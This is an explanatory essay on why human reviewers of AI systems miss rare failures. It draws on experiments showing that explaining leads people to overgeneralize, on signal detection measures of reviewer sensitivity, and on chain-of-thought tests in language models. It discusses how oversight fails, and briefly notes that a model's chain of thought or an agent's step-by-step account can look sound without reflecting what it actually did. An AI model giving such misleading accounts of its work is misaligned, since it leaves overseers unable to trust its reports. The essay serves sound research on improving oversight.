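# How seeking explanations can lead human overseers of AI to miss exceptions

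## Explanations, rules and rare failures in AI oversight

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define this oversight as a deliberate activity and judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The overseer, or reviewer, often works from an explanation of what the system did and why.

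Suppose a shop uses a language model to decide refund requests, and a reviewer starts the day with a one-page account of how the model behaves. According to this account, it approves requests that arrive within thirty days of purchase and refuses later ones. Forty decisions in a row fit the account. The model then refuses a customer who bought a kettle on 3 November and wrote in on 20 November, because it read "3/11" on the receipt as 11 March. Its stated reason is that the request falls outside the thirty-day limit. The account led the reviewer to expect that reason for a refusal, so the reviewer lets the refusal stand.

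The account in this example states a rule, meaning a pattern that covers most or all of the cases seen. The kettle is an exception, a case that does not fit the rule, and the reviewer has overgeneralized by applying the rule to it. Something similar happens in the laboratory, where people who explain what they are studying can be slower to learn the exceptions (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, *The Hazards of Explanation*, 2013). This finding may not carry over to reviewers, because the participants produced explanations, whereas reviewers mostly read them, and because the failures that matter in an AI system may be far rarer than the exceptions in a psychology experiment.

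### Explanation as unification

The reason to expect such an effect comes from the philosophy of science. In Carl Hempel's account of explanation, the best known of the twentieth century, explaining a phenomenon means deducing it from laws. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, objected that a deduction may give people grounds to expect something without helping them understand it. For example, people can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but this doesn't explain why storms happen.

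In Friedman's alternative account, science explains by reducing the number of independent facts that people must take as given. His example is the kinetic theory of gases. Before the theory, physicists had to accept separately that gases roughly obey the Boyle–Charles law (which relates pressure, volume and temperature), that they obey Graham's law of diffusion, and that they have the heat capacities they have. All of these follow from one assumption, that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. Planetary orbits and the motion of falling bodies follow from the same laws.

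Counting facts turns out to be awkward. Anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman's answer was to count only the parts that people could accept independently, on grounds that would not also be enough for accepting the whole. A string of four laws breaks up into four such parts, so joining them reduces nothing. Formally, a statement S reduces a set of laws A when the count for A together with S is smaller than the count for A alone: card(A ∪ {S}) < card(A). S then explains a law if the law follows from S and S reduces the set of its own independently acceptable consequences. (Friedman's final definition is slightly looser, so that adding an irrelevant law to a good explanation does not spoil it.)

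Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), kept Friedman's idea but counted patterns of argument instead, partly because Friedman's version had run into technical difficulties. A template such as "organisms with two copies of gene variant A develop trait P" yields a new conclusion each time someone fills in A and P. In his account, the best set of explanations yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, provided the patterns are strict enough that their instances resemble each other.

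Friedman was writing about general laws and said that explanations of particular events are comparatively rare in physical science. Kitcher's patterns also cover particular cases, such as why Mars follows the path it does. Williams and colleagues took from both philosophers the idea that a good explanation shows a fact or observation to be an instance of a broad pattern. They therefore predicted that people who try to explain something would look for broad patterns and pay less attention to what is peculiar to one case. This would help them when the pattern always holds, but lead them to overgeneralize when it has exceptions.

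The philosophy does not recommend ignoring exceptions. Kitcher admits only arguments whose premises people already accept, which rules out a rule with a known counterexample. The prediction is about what people search for when they ask why, which may be a rule they have not yet checked. The prediction also depends on one theory among several. Wesley Salmon championed a rival causal approach, in which explaining an event means tracing how it came about, and an unusual event can have as good a causal history as a common one. A reviewer who took this approach when asking why the model refused the kettle refund would look at the date and find the mistake.

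Experiments must therefore settle whether ordinary explanation-seeking (trying to answer why something is so, prompted or not) resembles unification. Lombrozo finds some support for this in a review entry titled *Explanation*. People tend to prefer explanations that cover more of what they have observed, although an early study of this did not rule out that the broader explanations simply seemed more probable. But people hold it against an explanation if it predicts effects that nobody has checked for. Looking for a broader explanation can also steer people away from a flawed rule. In one experiment, people learned to sort eight robots into two kinds. An easy rule covered six of the robots and a subtle one covered all eight, and the participants who had to explain found the subtle rule more often.

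### What reviewers read

Reviewers of AI systems see three main kinds of explanatory text. A rationale is written for a reader and gives reasons for an answer, such as "refused because the request falls outside the thirty-day limit." A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, which might include the dates and the subtraction. An interpretability summary briefly describes, in words or numbers, what some part of the model does, such as "this unit responds to expired deadlines."

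A chain of thought need not reflect what caused the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the answer came about. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that the step-by-step accounts AI agents attach to their work can look rigorous whether or not the work was sound.

In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, participants explained aloud, in their own words, why an item belonged where it did. A reviewer who is given a rationale already has the rule, which could help or hurt the reviewer. Williams and colleagues expect a prompt to explain to have little effect when learners can already find and apply the broad pattern, for example because they have had good instruction, and a clear rationale is a kind of instruction. If the harm comes from searching for a pattern, a reader who doesn't have to search may avoid it, and may also have more attention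 for checking cases. But a reader who has the rule can still overapply it, and a reader puzzled by a rationale will start asking why without being prompted.

Some evidence in Lombrozo's review comes closer to reading an explanation than to inventing one. Participants saw data on how frequent different causes were, then chose between explanations for a set of effects. Those who picked the simpler explanation when the frequencies did not justify it later misremembered the frequencies in a way that made their choice look more probable than it was. So an appealing explanation can go along with a distorted memory of the evidence even when people did not invent the explanation themselves. These studies did not test whether anyone spotted a rare failure.

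### Why accuracy hides rare failures

If 10 of 1,000 outputs are failures, a reviewer who approves every output is 99% accurate but catches none of the failures.

Two rates describe the work better. The hit rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Signal detection theory, a framework for describing how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"):

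d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(4%) is about −1.75. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer flags errors and sound items equally often and so cannot tell them apart. Four imaginary reviewers of the same 1,000 outputs come out like this:

| Reviewer | Failures flagged (of 10) | Sound outputs flagged (of 990) | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
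|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Flags a tenth at random | 1 | 99 | 89.2% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Flags sparingly | 5 | 5 | 99.0% | 50% | 0.5% | 2.6 |
| Flags readily | 8 | 40 | 95.8% | 80% | 4.0% | 2.6 |

The sparing reviewer catches half the failures but has exactly the same accuracy as the reviewer who catches none. The ready reviewer catches the most failures but is less accurate than the other two. The sparing and ready reviewers have the same d′, which means they are equally good at telling failures from sound outputs. They differ only in their criterion, the signal detection theory term for how much evidence a reviewer needs before flagging an output.

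A reviewer who approves everything has no defined d′, because z of zero is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the usual correction, which is to add half an item to each count and one to each total. With so few failures, the correction is misleading. It changes a hit rate of 0 in 10 to 4.5% and a false-alarm rate of 0 in 990 to 0.05%, so a reviewer who never looked at anything gets a d′ of about 1.6. When failures are rare, the uncorrected hit rate needs to be reported alongside d′.

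The same paper gives a formula in which the best threshold for flagging an output rises with the ratio of sound outputs to failures, here 99 to 1. If a miss matters no more than a false alarm, and a catch no more than a correct approval, the reviewer should flag an output only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to come from a failure as from a sound output. A reviewer who follows this rule will miss many failures but will be acting sensibly given those stakes. A low hit rate on rare failures therefore does not prove bias. It may mean that the reviewer, or the employer, has given too little weight to misses.

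Researchers have recently applied this framework to AI oversight, including Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to people who decide with AI support, because measures of performance and reliance can miss a shift in the threshold. Chen and colleagues demonstrate such a shift, though in five language models rather than in people. The models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error, and always had access to a customer review that exposed the error. As the accompanying explanation of the work grew more detailed, the overall hit rate stayed above 99%, but the most susceptible model became more suspicious of sound recommendations, and its false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Because half the recommendations were bad, the experiment has no bearing on rare failures.

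### Three places where an exception can be lost

A reviewer may miss the kettle refund for reasons that have nothing to do with how people reason.

The failures may be missing from the sample of cases shown. If whoever wrote the account looked at 50 of the 1,000 decisions, picked at random, there is about a 60% chance that they saw none of the 10 failures. In that case, the account would be honest, but the reviewer could not have learned about the failures from it.

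Even if the sample included the failure, the summary may have left it out. "The model applies the thirty-day limit" is a fair description of nearly every decision, but it omits misread dates. Summaries can also keep what was said but lose what it referred to. Chen and colleagues give the example of a compliance dashboard that puts every complaint about price in one panel, so nobody can tell which restaurant a complaint was about.

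A reviewer can also have everything needed to see the mistake on screen and still misjudge the case and let it pass. Only this kind of miss could be due to the psychological bias. An experiment that tests for the bias has to show participants the exceptions, because otherwise a miss may just mean that they never received the information.

Gaube and colleagues use slightly different categories, asking whether overseers have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. In their scheme, a faulty sample and a faulty summary both count as missing information. A lapse of judgement may be a failure to notice information or a failure to interpret it correctly, and seeking explanations could plausibly cause either.

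### Other reasons for the same miss

A reviewer's lapse of judgement can have several causes. If seeking explanations is the cause, misses should be concentrated among exceptions to a rule, and should be more common when the reviewer tries to explain the model's behavior.

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. If over-reliance explains why reviewers miss errors, they will miss them whether or not the errors break a pattern, and will miss more of them the more they trust the model. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also notes the opposite fault, in which people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override sound outputs.

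Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. It predicts errors in the direction the reviewer already leaned, so a reviewer who distrusted the model from the start would raise false alarms instead of missing failures. Confirmation bias is hard to separate fully from explanation-seeking. Lombrozo reports that prompts to explain made learners favour patterns that agreed with their prior beliefs, which suggests that the two can combine.

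If inattention causes misses, they should become more common as failures become rarer, whether or not reviewers see an explanation. There is strong evidence for this from studies of rare events, but the participants were searching images and neither produced nor read explanations. In a simulated baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Training does not remove the problem, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings of it in radiologists and airport screeners. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. In real cancer and baggage screening, targets often appear in well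 under 1% of cases, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. A reviewer facing 10 failures in 1,000 outputs might therefore miss several of them even without an explanation.

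## The vehicle and charity experiments

Williams and colleagues tested whether explaining makes exceptions harder to learn by showing the same exceptions to participants who explained and participants who did not. Participants learned about vehicles in the first experiment and about people who give to charity in the second. In both experiments, participants produced their own explanations and never read anyone else's.

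### Ten vehicles and a rule with exceptions

In the first experiment, 240 people from the University of California, Berkeley learned to sort ten vehicles into two made-up categories, Dax and Kez. Each description listed five features. One was a colour that no other vehicle had. Another suggested a cold climate for Daxes, such as "drives on glaciers" or "heavily insulated", and a warm climate for Kezes, such as "drives in jungles" or "lightly insulated". The other three, the number of doors, the transmission and the seat covers, did not help tell the categories apart.

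Participants had up to ten seconds to guess a vehicle's category. They then learned whether they were right and had seven seconds to study the vehicle with its correct label. During that time, half of them explained aloud why the vehicle might be a Dax (or a Kez), and the other half said aloud whatever they were thinking. Each round had ten vehicles, and the rounds continued until the participant sorted all ten correctly or had completed 15 rounds.

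For half of the participants in each group, the climate rule had no exceptions. For the rest, the researchers swapped the climate features of one Dax and one Kez in every round. Suppose the blue Dax gets "drives in jungles" and the cyan Kez gets "drives on glaciers". A participant who sorts by climate gets these two wrong and scores 8 out of 10, while one who remembers the category of each colour scores 10. The swapped features changed from one round to the next, so participants could not memorise the exceptions to the climate rule and could reliably get a perfect score only by using the colours.

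When the rule had exceptions, 31 of the 60 explainers (52%) never managed a perfect round, compared with 15 of the 60 people who thought aloud (25%). The explainers took 11.5 rounds on average and the others took 10.2. The gap between these averages was 0.38 times the typical spread between individuals (d = 0.38). If scores followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen explainer would take longer than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time.

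The averages hide something about who was slow. If they count everyone who never finished as taking 15 rounds, then the explainers who did finish needed about 7.8 rounds, and the people who finished while thinking aloud needed about 8.6. The whole gap comes from people who never got there. (This doesn't mean that explaining sped up the rest, because the explainers who finished may have been the quicker learners to begin with.)

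When the rule had no exceptions, the explainers were slightly faster (6.9 rounds versus 7.9), but a difference that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The effect of explaining depended on whether the rule had exceptions, and this interaction was statistically significant. That counts against the idea that explaining just makes people concentrate harder, since more concentration should have helped in both cases.

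### What the participants had learned

After the last round, participants classified each colour and each climate feature on its own. They then saw items whose colour and climate feature pointed to different categories, such as a vehicle described only as blue and lightly insulated. Finally, they typed any differences they had noticed between Daxes and Kezes. The full figures come from *Why does explaining help learning?*, the 2010 conference paper by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder that first reported the data.

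| Measure | No exceptions, explained | No exceptions, thought aloud | Exceptions, explained | Exceptions, thought aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate features classified correctly | 83% | 74% | 70% | 60% |
| Colours classified correctly | 78% | 83% | 81% | 89% |
| Conflicting items sorted by colour | 40% | 55% | 63% | 83% |
| Participants who mentioned climate | 62% | 43% | 28% | 10% |
| Participants who mentioned colour | 37% | 57% | 45% | 70% |

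Explainers knew more about climate and less about colour, whether or not the rule had exceptions. The items on which colour and climate conflicted come closest to measuring overgeneralization. In the version with exceptions, the colours had been right every time and the climate rule only eight times in ten, yet explainers went with climate on 37% of these items, compared with 17% for the people who had thought aloud.

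It isn't clear how many explainers found the climate rule and kept using it. Only 28% of the people who saw exceptions mentioned climate when they described the categories. Some of the others may have used the rule without reporting it, and some may have spent the rounds looking for a rule they never found. Williams and colleagues allow for both when they write that explainers persisted in "seeking or applying" broad patterns. Recordings of what people said might have shown which they did, but a computer error destroyed nearly all of them.

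No participant in the experiment received the rule from someone else, so the results do not show whether the harm would extend to a reviewer who gets the rule from a rationale.

### Who gives to charity

Participants in the vehicle experiment who were asked to explain may have looked for a pattern because the request suggested that the experimenter had put one there. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder raised this objection to their own work in *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns*, a 2011 conference paper. To address it, they told the comparison group that it would have to explain later. Both groups then had the same reason to expect a pattern, but only one explained while learning.

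The second experiment in the 2013 paper used this comparison with 164 participants, who learned whether each of ten people gave to charity rarely or frequently. Each person had a name and a picture, which were enough to identify them, along with an age and a personality trait. In one version, younger people and extraverts rarely gave, while older people and introverts gave frequently. College major and place of residence did not predict giving. Participants had ten seconds to guess and another ten to study the answer, and they went through the ten people five times.

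Half of the participants saw patterns without exceptions. For the others, the researchers swapped some of the details. Kevin, for example, is 23 and rarely gives. He is "energetic" in the version without exceptions but "quiet" in the version with them, where he breaks the personality pattern but still fits the age pattern. In that version, four of the ten people were exceptions, two to each pattern, so either pattern alone gave the right answer for eight people.

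Explaining made almost no difference to the error rate when the patterns always held (d = 0.08). When the patterns had exceptions, the explainers made more errors than the comparison group (d = 0.54). Assuming normal distributions, as before, a randomly chosen explainer would do worse than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 65% of the time.

Williams and colleagues chose charitable giving partly because it was a harder test of their theory. People more readily point to something particular about the individual when explaining what a person does than when explaining why a vehicle belongs to a category. So if explaining still drew attention away from individuals, the effect probably did not depend on the oddness of Daxes and Kezes.

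### How strong the evidence is

The experiments support two claims, but not equally well. One is that explaining hurts learning when a rule has exceptions but not when the rule always holds. The interaction behind this claim was significant in both experiments, though the effects were moderate and the key p-values were not far below the usual 5% threshold.

The other claim is that the extra errors fall on the exceptions, which would link the effect to overgeneralization rather than to a general harm from explaining. In the charity experiment, the explainers made significantly more errors than the comparison group on the people who broke a pattern, already in the second round and still in the fifth. They also made somewhat more errors on the people who fitted both patterns, but not significantly more. Showing that explaining affects exceptions in particular requires testing whether these two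 gaps differ from each other, and that difference was marginally significant (p = .054).

Williams and colleagues had expected the explainers to do better on the people who fitted the patterns, and they speculate that the explainers kept switching between age and personality when they ran into exceptions. For example, a participant who got Kevin wrong by personality might try age, and then get someone else wrong. But age and personality gave the same answer for the six people who fitted both patterns, so switching alone should not have caused mistakes there, although a participant who was still unsure which way a pattern ran could have made them. The vehicle experiment better supports the idea of a trade-off, since explaining improved participants' knowledge of climate features and reduced the same participants' knowledge of colours.

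In that experiment, the researchers collected all the data for the version with exceptions before collecting any for the version without them, so they did not assign people to the two versions at random. They did randomly assign people to explain or think aloud, so the comparison between 52% and 25% is sound, but the comparison across versions could partly reflect differences between the people who took part at different times.

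The 2011 conference paper reports a weaker version of the charity result. Its 188 participants, some in the laboratory and some online, learned about ten people with a single personality pattern and two exceptions. The effect of explaining again depended on whether the pattern held, at least in the first two rounds. But the harm on the exceptions themselves was only a trend (p = .085) and faded with practice, and explaining had no significant effect on the tests after learning. In the 2013 experiment, by the same research group, the harm lasted through the fifth round.

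No independent group appears to have published a direct replication of either 2013 experiment. Williams and colleagues review older studies that offer some indirect support. In a 1991 study by Needham and Begg, people who explained the solutions to riddle-like problems were later better at solving similar problems, but worse at remembering the examples, than people who had tried to memorise the solutions. Kuhn and Katz found in 2009 that students who had explained causal claims later justified such claims by describing how a cause might work, while ignoring data on whether cause and effect occurred together. These studies make it more plausible that explaining can draw attention away from particular cases, but they did not test exceptions to a rule.

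Some evidence also suggests that the preference for broad explanations starts early. In experiments with 114 five-year-olds, Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues found that children who explained what they saw were more likely to favour the hypothesis that covered more of their observations (*Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*). This doesn't show that the preference leads children to get exceptions wrong.

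### Exceptions with and without a reason

Williams and colleagues say they designed the materials to bring out the effect. They used short lists of features, and the most reliable feature explained nothing. For example, there is no reason why a blue vehicle should be a Dax. A participant who asks why will find "because it is built for the cold" far more satisfying than "because it is blue", even though only the color rule works every time.

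Unlike the exceptions in the vehicle experiment, many failures of AI systems have a cause that a reviewer could find by asking why. The refused kettle had such a cause, the misread date. Williams and colleagues recognise that explaining an exception can sometimes lead people to something new, as when a scientific anomaly comes before a change of theory, but they leave the question of when this happens to later research.

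The exceptions were also common. In the vehicle experiment, 20% of the items broke the rule, so a participant who relied on climate was corrected twice a round, or 30 times over 15 rounds. If exceptions made up 1% of cases, the same 150 trials would contain one or two. Participants also learned the right answer every time, whereas a reviewer who approves a bad output often hears nothing more about it.

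Rarer exceptions and less feedback might make the bias worse, because the reviewer would see little evidence against the rule. The 2011 paper suggests this too, noting that people outside the laboratory seldom get such clear feedback on mistaken beliefs. But explaining may make less difference when almost everybody overlooks the exceptions anyway. The experiments compared only two exceptions in ten with none, so they can't show which possibility is right. They also did not measure hit rates on rare failures.

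*Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies*, by Williams, Walker and Lombrozo, reports a later experiment that did vary the number of awkward cases. In it, 275 adults tried to work out how a university ranked students from different courses. The university's rule compared each student's distance from the class average with how much scores in that class usually varied. By this rule, a student four points above average in a class where scores typically vary by three points ranks higher than a student six points above average in a class where they vary by eight. Most people start with simpler ideas, such as that the student with the higher mark ranks higher.

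Participants studied five ranked pairs of students for 90 seconds each. Some typed an explanation of each ranking, and the others typed whatever thoughts they had. For one set of participants, four of the five rankings contradicted the simple ideas, and the explainers learned the university's rule better than the others did. For another set, only one ranking did, and the explainers learned slightly less than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Williams and colleagues suggest that these explainers may have dismissed the lone contradiction, perhaps as a clerical error.

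In this task the awkward cases all followed a better rule, so noticing them helped participants in a way it could not with the vehicles. The result still bears on what a reviewer might do after a single surprise. A reviewer may easily explain away one refused kettle among forty ordinary decisions, but would find four odd refusals out of five much harder to ignore, and might find out about the dates while trying to explain them. As before, the participants produced explanations and the researchers tested what rule they learned, without asking anyone to spot failures.

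### The vehicle task with language models

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025) tests whether a chain of thought makes language models do worse on six tasks where thinking in words makes people do worse. One of the six is a version of the vehicle task. In that task the models produced the reasoning themselves, so the results show how reasoning before answering affects a model. They don't directly show how reading that reasoning affects a person.

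The researchers made 240 lists of ten vehicles. A licence plate replaced the unique colour, and a climate feature again matched the category about 80% of the time. The model saw one vehicle at a time, guessed its class and then received the right answer. In one condition the model had to reply with a single letter. In the other, the prompt told it to think step by step first. The published figures for the average number of rounds are these:

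| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

All three models needed more than twice as many rounds with a chain of thought as without one. GPT-4o often failed to finish within the 15-round limit, and its average score levelled off at about 8 out of 10, which is the score that the climate rule gives. Liu and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought probably pushed the model towards the general rule and away from the earlier answers.

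The models' results strikingly resembled those of the human participants, but the task was much easier for the models. Every prompt contained the full history of vehicles, guesses and corrections, and the same ten vehicles appeared in every round. After the first round, a model could find the earlier entry with the same licence plate and copy the answer, whereas human participants had to rely on memory. The participants also explained each answer after receiving it, while the models reasoned before guessing.

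Two follow-up tests with GPT-4o help to show what went wrong. In the first, the researchers replaced the licence plate with a "plate type" of 0 or 1 that matched the vehicle's class perfectly, so a simple rule covered all ten vehicles. When GPT-4o answered directly, it needed 1.84 rounds on average, but with a chain of thought it failed to get a perfect round within the seven-round limit in 29 out of 30 attempts. A search for the broadest rule doesn't easily explain this failure, because plate type was the broadest rule. The result also differs from the robot experiment, where explaining helped people find a subtle rule that covered every case. GPT-4o may have favoured climate because it looked like a meaningful reason for putting a vehicle in a class.

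The second test changed the instructions. Telling the model to focus on the licence plate helped only a little, and the model got a perfect round in 11 of 30 attempts. When the prompt instead told it to check first whether any earlier vehicle had the same plate, it succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts, taking an average of 3.6 rounds. With both instructions, it got everything right in the second round every time, with or without a chain of thought. So the model could reason its way to the right answers but did not do so by default. But whoever wrote these prompts already knew that the licence plate was the feature to check.

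### Newer models, and models as reviewers

The three models in the vehicle task are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026. Two recent papers study related questions. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant in a social situation, but on some trick questions it let them talk themselves out of a correct first answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length were more accurate than ordinary ones on four of six benchmarks but did worse on LogiQA2, which the paper treats as a pattern-matching task.

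*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests exceptions more directly, by having models apply written rules that contain chains of exceptions. GPT-5.4, set to low reasoning effort, got all 11 of the relevant scenarios right. An earlier version of the paper reported 7 out of 11 and took this as a sign that performance depended on the amount of reasoning, but the current version withdraws that figure because it was probably caused by a fault in the test software. The model was given these exceptions as part of the rules. None of these newer tests measures whether a model can learn exceptions from corrections, as the vehicle task required.

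Suppose the refund shop has a second model check the first one's decisions. The checker has the thirty-day rule and a log of past corrections, including the kettle, where "3/11" turned out to mean 3 November. Another receipt from the same supplier arrives, dated "5/11". A checker that starts from the thirty-day rule might read this as 11 May and approve the first model's refusal, even though the log shows that this supplier writes the day first. The results of Liu and colleagues make this a reasonable concern, and their second follow-up test suggests telling the checker to look for similar past cases before it reasons about the new one.

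Direct answers did so well in the vehicle task because every vehicle came back with the same licence plate, so the model could match it to an earlier entry. In the first round, when all the vehicles were new, GPT-4o did better with a chain of thought, since a rule that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than guessing. A model reviewer also has no earlier entry to match when a failure is new, so it would be a mistake to conclude that model reviewers should answer without reasoning.

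Reasoning also helped one model in a task that looks more like reviewing. Liu and colleagues asked models whether two statements contradicted each other. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird had shown in 2012 that explaining how both statements could be true makes a contradiction harder for people to notice. But GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of statements rose from 53% to 94% when it reasoned first, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got slightly worse on the same statements. Half of the items were contradictions, so this test is no more informative about rare failures than the vehicle task. A developer could learn more by planting a few known exceptions in a large set of sound outputs and comparing the checker's hit rate and false-alarm rate with and without a chain of thought.

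## The creature experiments and the limits of the effect

In the vehicle experiment, explainers did worse when no broad rule covered all ten vehicles. In the robot experiment, where a subtle rule covered every case, they did better. These results raise the question of what people dislike about exceptions when they explain. An exception makes a rule's predictions wrong, but it also spoils a simple, broad account. People who mind only the wrong predictions should be content to learn which cases are exceptions, while those who want a simple account will keep looking for a better one.

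### Eight robots and two rules

*The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010) describes the robot experiment, which had 150 participants. The eight robots were four "glorps" and four "drents". Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so sorting by body shape was right for six of the eight robots (the 75% rule). No two robots had the same feet, but every glorp had pointy feet and every drent had flat ones. Sorting by feet was right for all eight (the 100% rule), but this pattern was harder to spot.

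Participants studied each robot for 50 seconds with its correct label, and kept a sheet showing all eight. Half of them typed an explanation of why the robot might be a glorp or a drent, and the others typed a description of it. Afterwards they said what they thought the difference was:

| Difference reported | Explained (75 people) | Described (75 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feet (100% rule) | 26 | 6 |
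| Body (75% rule) | 14 | 40 |
| Neither | 35 | 29 |

Explaining didn't help people find more rules overall, since 40 explainers and 46 describers found a rule, but it did change which rule they found. The describers mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, but they tended to write "triangle" where an explainer might write "pointy", a word that fits several robots.

The describers were later better than the explainers at recognising the six ordinary robots, which fitted the body rule. This advantage was significant only among people who had found neither rule, so explaining may have impaired memory of the robots only when the search for a rule failed. Similarly, the gap between the groups in the vehicle experiment came from the people who never managed a perfect round.

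A second experiment, with 240 people, tested whether drawing attention to the exceptions is enough. Everyone saw all eight robots three times and then spent 90 seconds on each of two. For half of the participants, these two were the exceptions to the body rule. Of the 60 people who explained the exceptions, 26 found the feet rule, compared with 8 of the 60 who looked at the same two robots and thought aloud. Nearly as many, 22 out of 60, found it after explaining two ordinary robots, perhaps because most of them had noticed the exceptions anyway.

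Explaining the exceptions also seemed to make people less likely to rely on the body rule. Ten of the 60 people who explained exceptions still relied on it, compared with 19 of the 60 who explained ordinary robots (p = .055). This fits the result of the university ranking task, in which explaining helped people give up a mistaken idea when most of the cases contradicted it. It also suggests that showing a reviewer an odd output may achieve little unless the reviewer tries to explain it.

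In these two experiments the researchers told people to explain. In a third, with 120 students, 60 studied the robots without being told to explain. Afterwards, 23 of those 60 said they had been trying to explain anyway. Five of the 23 found the feet rule and 11 settled for the body rule. Of the 29 students who were told to explain and did, 14 found the feet rule and only 2 settled for the body rule. The numbers are small, and people who explain without being told to may differ in other ways. But a reviewer who casually wonders why a model did something may be more like the 23 students than the 29, and may stop at the first rule that mostly works.

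### Creatures that eat flies or crabs

In the robot study, exceptions to the body rule made its predictions wrong and also made it less neat, so the study can't show which of these reasons kept the explainers searching. Kon and Lombrozo, in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, tried to separate the two. They invented eight creatures, four that eat flies and four that eat crabs. All the fly-eaters had upward snouts and all the crab-eaters had downward snouts, which gave a 100% rule. Three of the four fly-eaters lived on land and three of the four crab-eaters lived under water, which gave a more obvious 75% rule. Both rules made causal sense, since an upward snout can reach flies and flies are found on land.

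In one version, the two exceptions to the habitat rule had nothing useful in common. In the other, both exceptions were newborns, which were green and appeared beside eggs in a nest. Participants could then say that fly-eaters live on land and crab-eaters live in water, except for newborns, which do the reverse. This account is clumsier than the snout rule but predicts the diet of all eight creatures. If explainers only want correct predictions, it should satisfy them, and explaining should no longer lead more people to the snout rule.

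For the first experiment, Kon and Lombrozo recruited 443 adults online and excluded 124 who failed attention or memory checks or left questions blank. The remaining 319 spent 50 seconds on each creature, either explaining why it ate what it ate or writing down their thoughts, and then listed every pattern they had noticed. Across both versions, explainers reported the snout rule more often than the other participants did (p = .03). The researchers found no sign that this effect differed between versions (p = .6), which suggests that explainers wanted a rule without exceptions even when they could already predict everything.

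In the newborn version alone, however, the effect of explaining was not significant (p = .17), while in the other version it was (p = .03). The two effects did not differ significantly, so this does not show that the newborns weakened the effect. But with about 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Kon and Lombrozo called these results somewhat inconclusive and ran a second experiment that emphasized prediction more. Participants now guessed what each creature ate, learned whether they were right, and then explained or wrote down their thoughts. The researchers excluded 61 of the 164 people they recruited, which left about 26 in each group. Explainers again reported the snout rule more often (p = .05), but this result disappears when the excluded participants are included. In the newborn version alone, the effect was again not significant (p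 = .10). Kon and Lombrozo conclude that explainers look for simple patterns without exceptions and aren't satisfied with perfect prediction alone, though the researchers accept that meaningful exceptions might slightly reduce the effect. The results provide weak support for this conclusion.

The newborns did help people deal with the exceptions. In the second experiment, 45 participants found the habitat rule but not the snout rule. Those who saw the newborn version classified an average of 1.39 of the two exceptions correctly (70%), compared with 0.53 (27%) in the other version. People who know a rule can therefore do much better on its exceptions if the exceptions share a visible mark. This measure is closer to a reviewer's hit rate than a count of the rules people found is. But a quarter of the creatures were exceptions, and the researchers did not report the figures separately for people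 who explained.

Participants in the first experiment also rated explanations that the researchers had written. On a seven-point scale, they rated the snout explanation 2.39 points above the plain habitat explanation when the exceptions had nothing in common, but only 1.22 points above when the exceptions were newborns. So readers seem to mind exceptions less when they can see what the exceptions have in common.

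### Which situation a reviewer is in

The vehicle and robot results are compatible if explaining makes people look for a rule that covers every case. If such a rule exists, the exceptions to the obvious rule keep people searching, and some people find it. If there isn't one, they may keep searching in vain, or fall back on the obvious rule and disregard the cases that contradict it.

AI failures could put a reviewer in either situation. In the refund shop, a better account does exist, which is that the model applies the thirty-day limit but reads every date with the month first. This explains the refused kettle, and also the forty ordinary decisions if their dates could only be read one way. A clumsier account, similar to the one about newborns, is that the model applies the limit correctly except on receipts from this supplier. It doesn't identify the cause, but the reviewer can use it to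 decide which refusals to check, and that may be all the reviewer needs. Other failures may have no common cause that anyone could find by reading outputs, and a reviewer who looks for one is in the same position as the people who learned about the vehicles.

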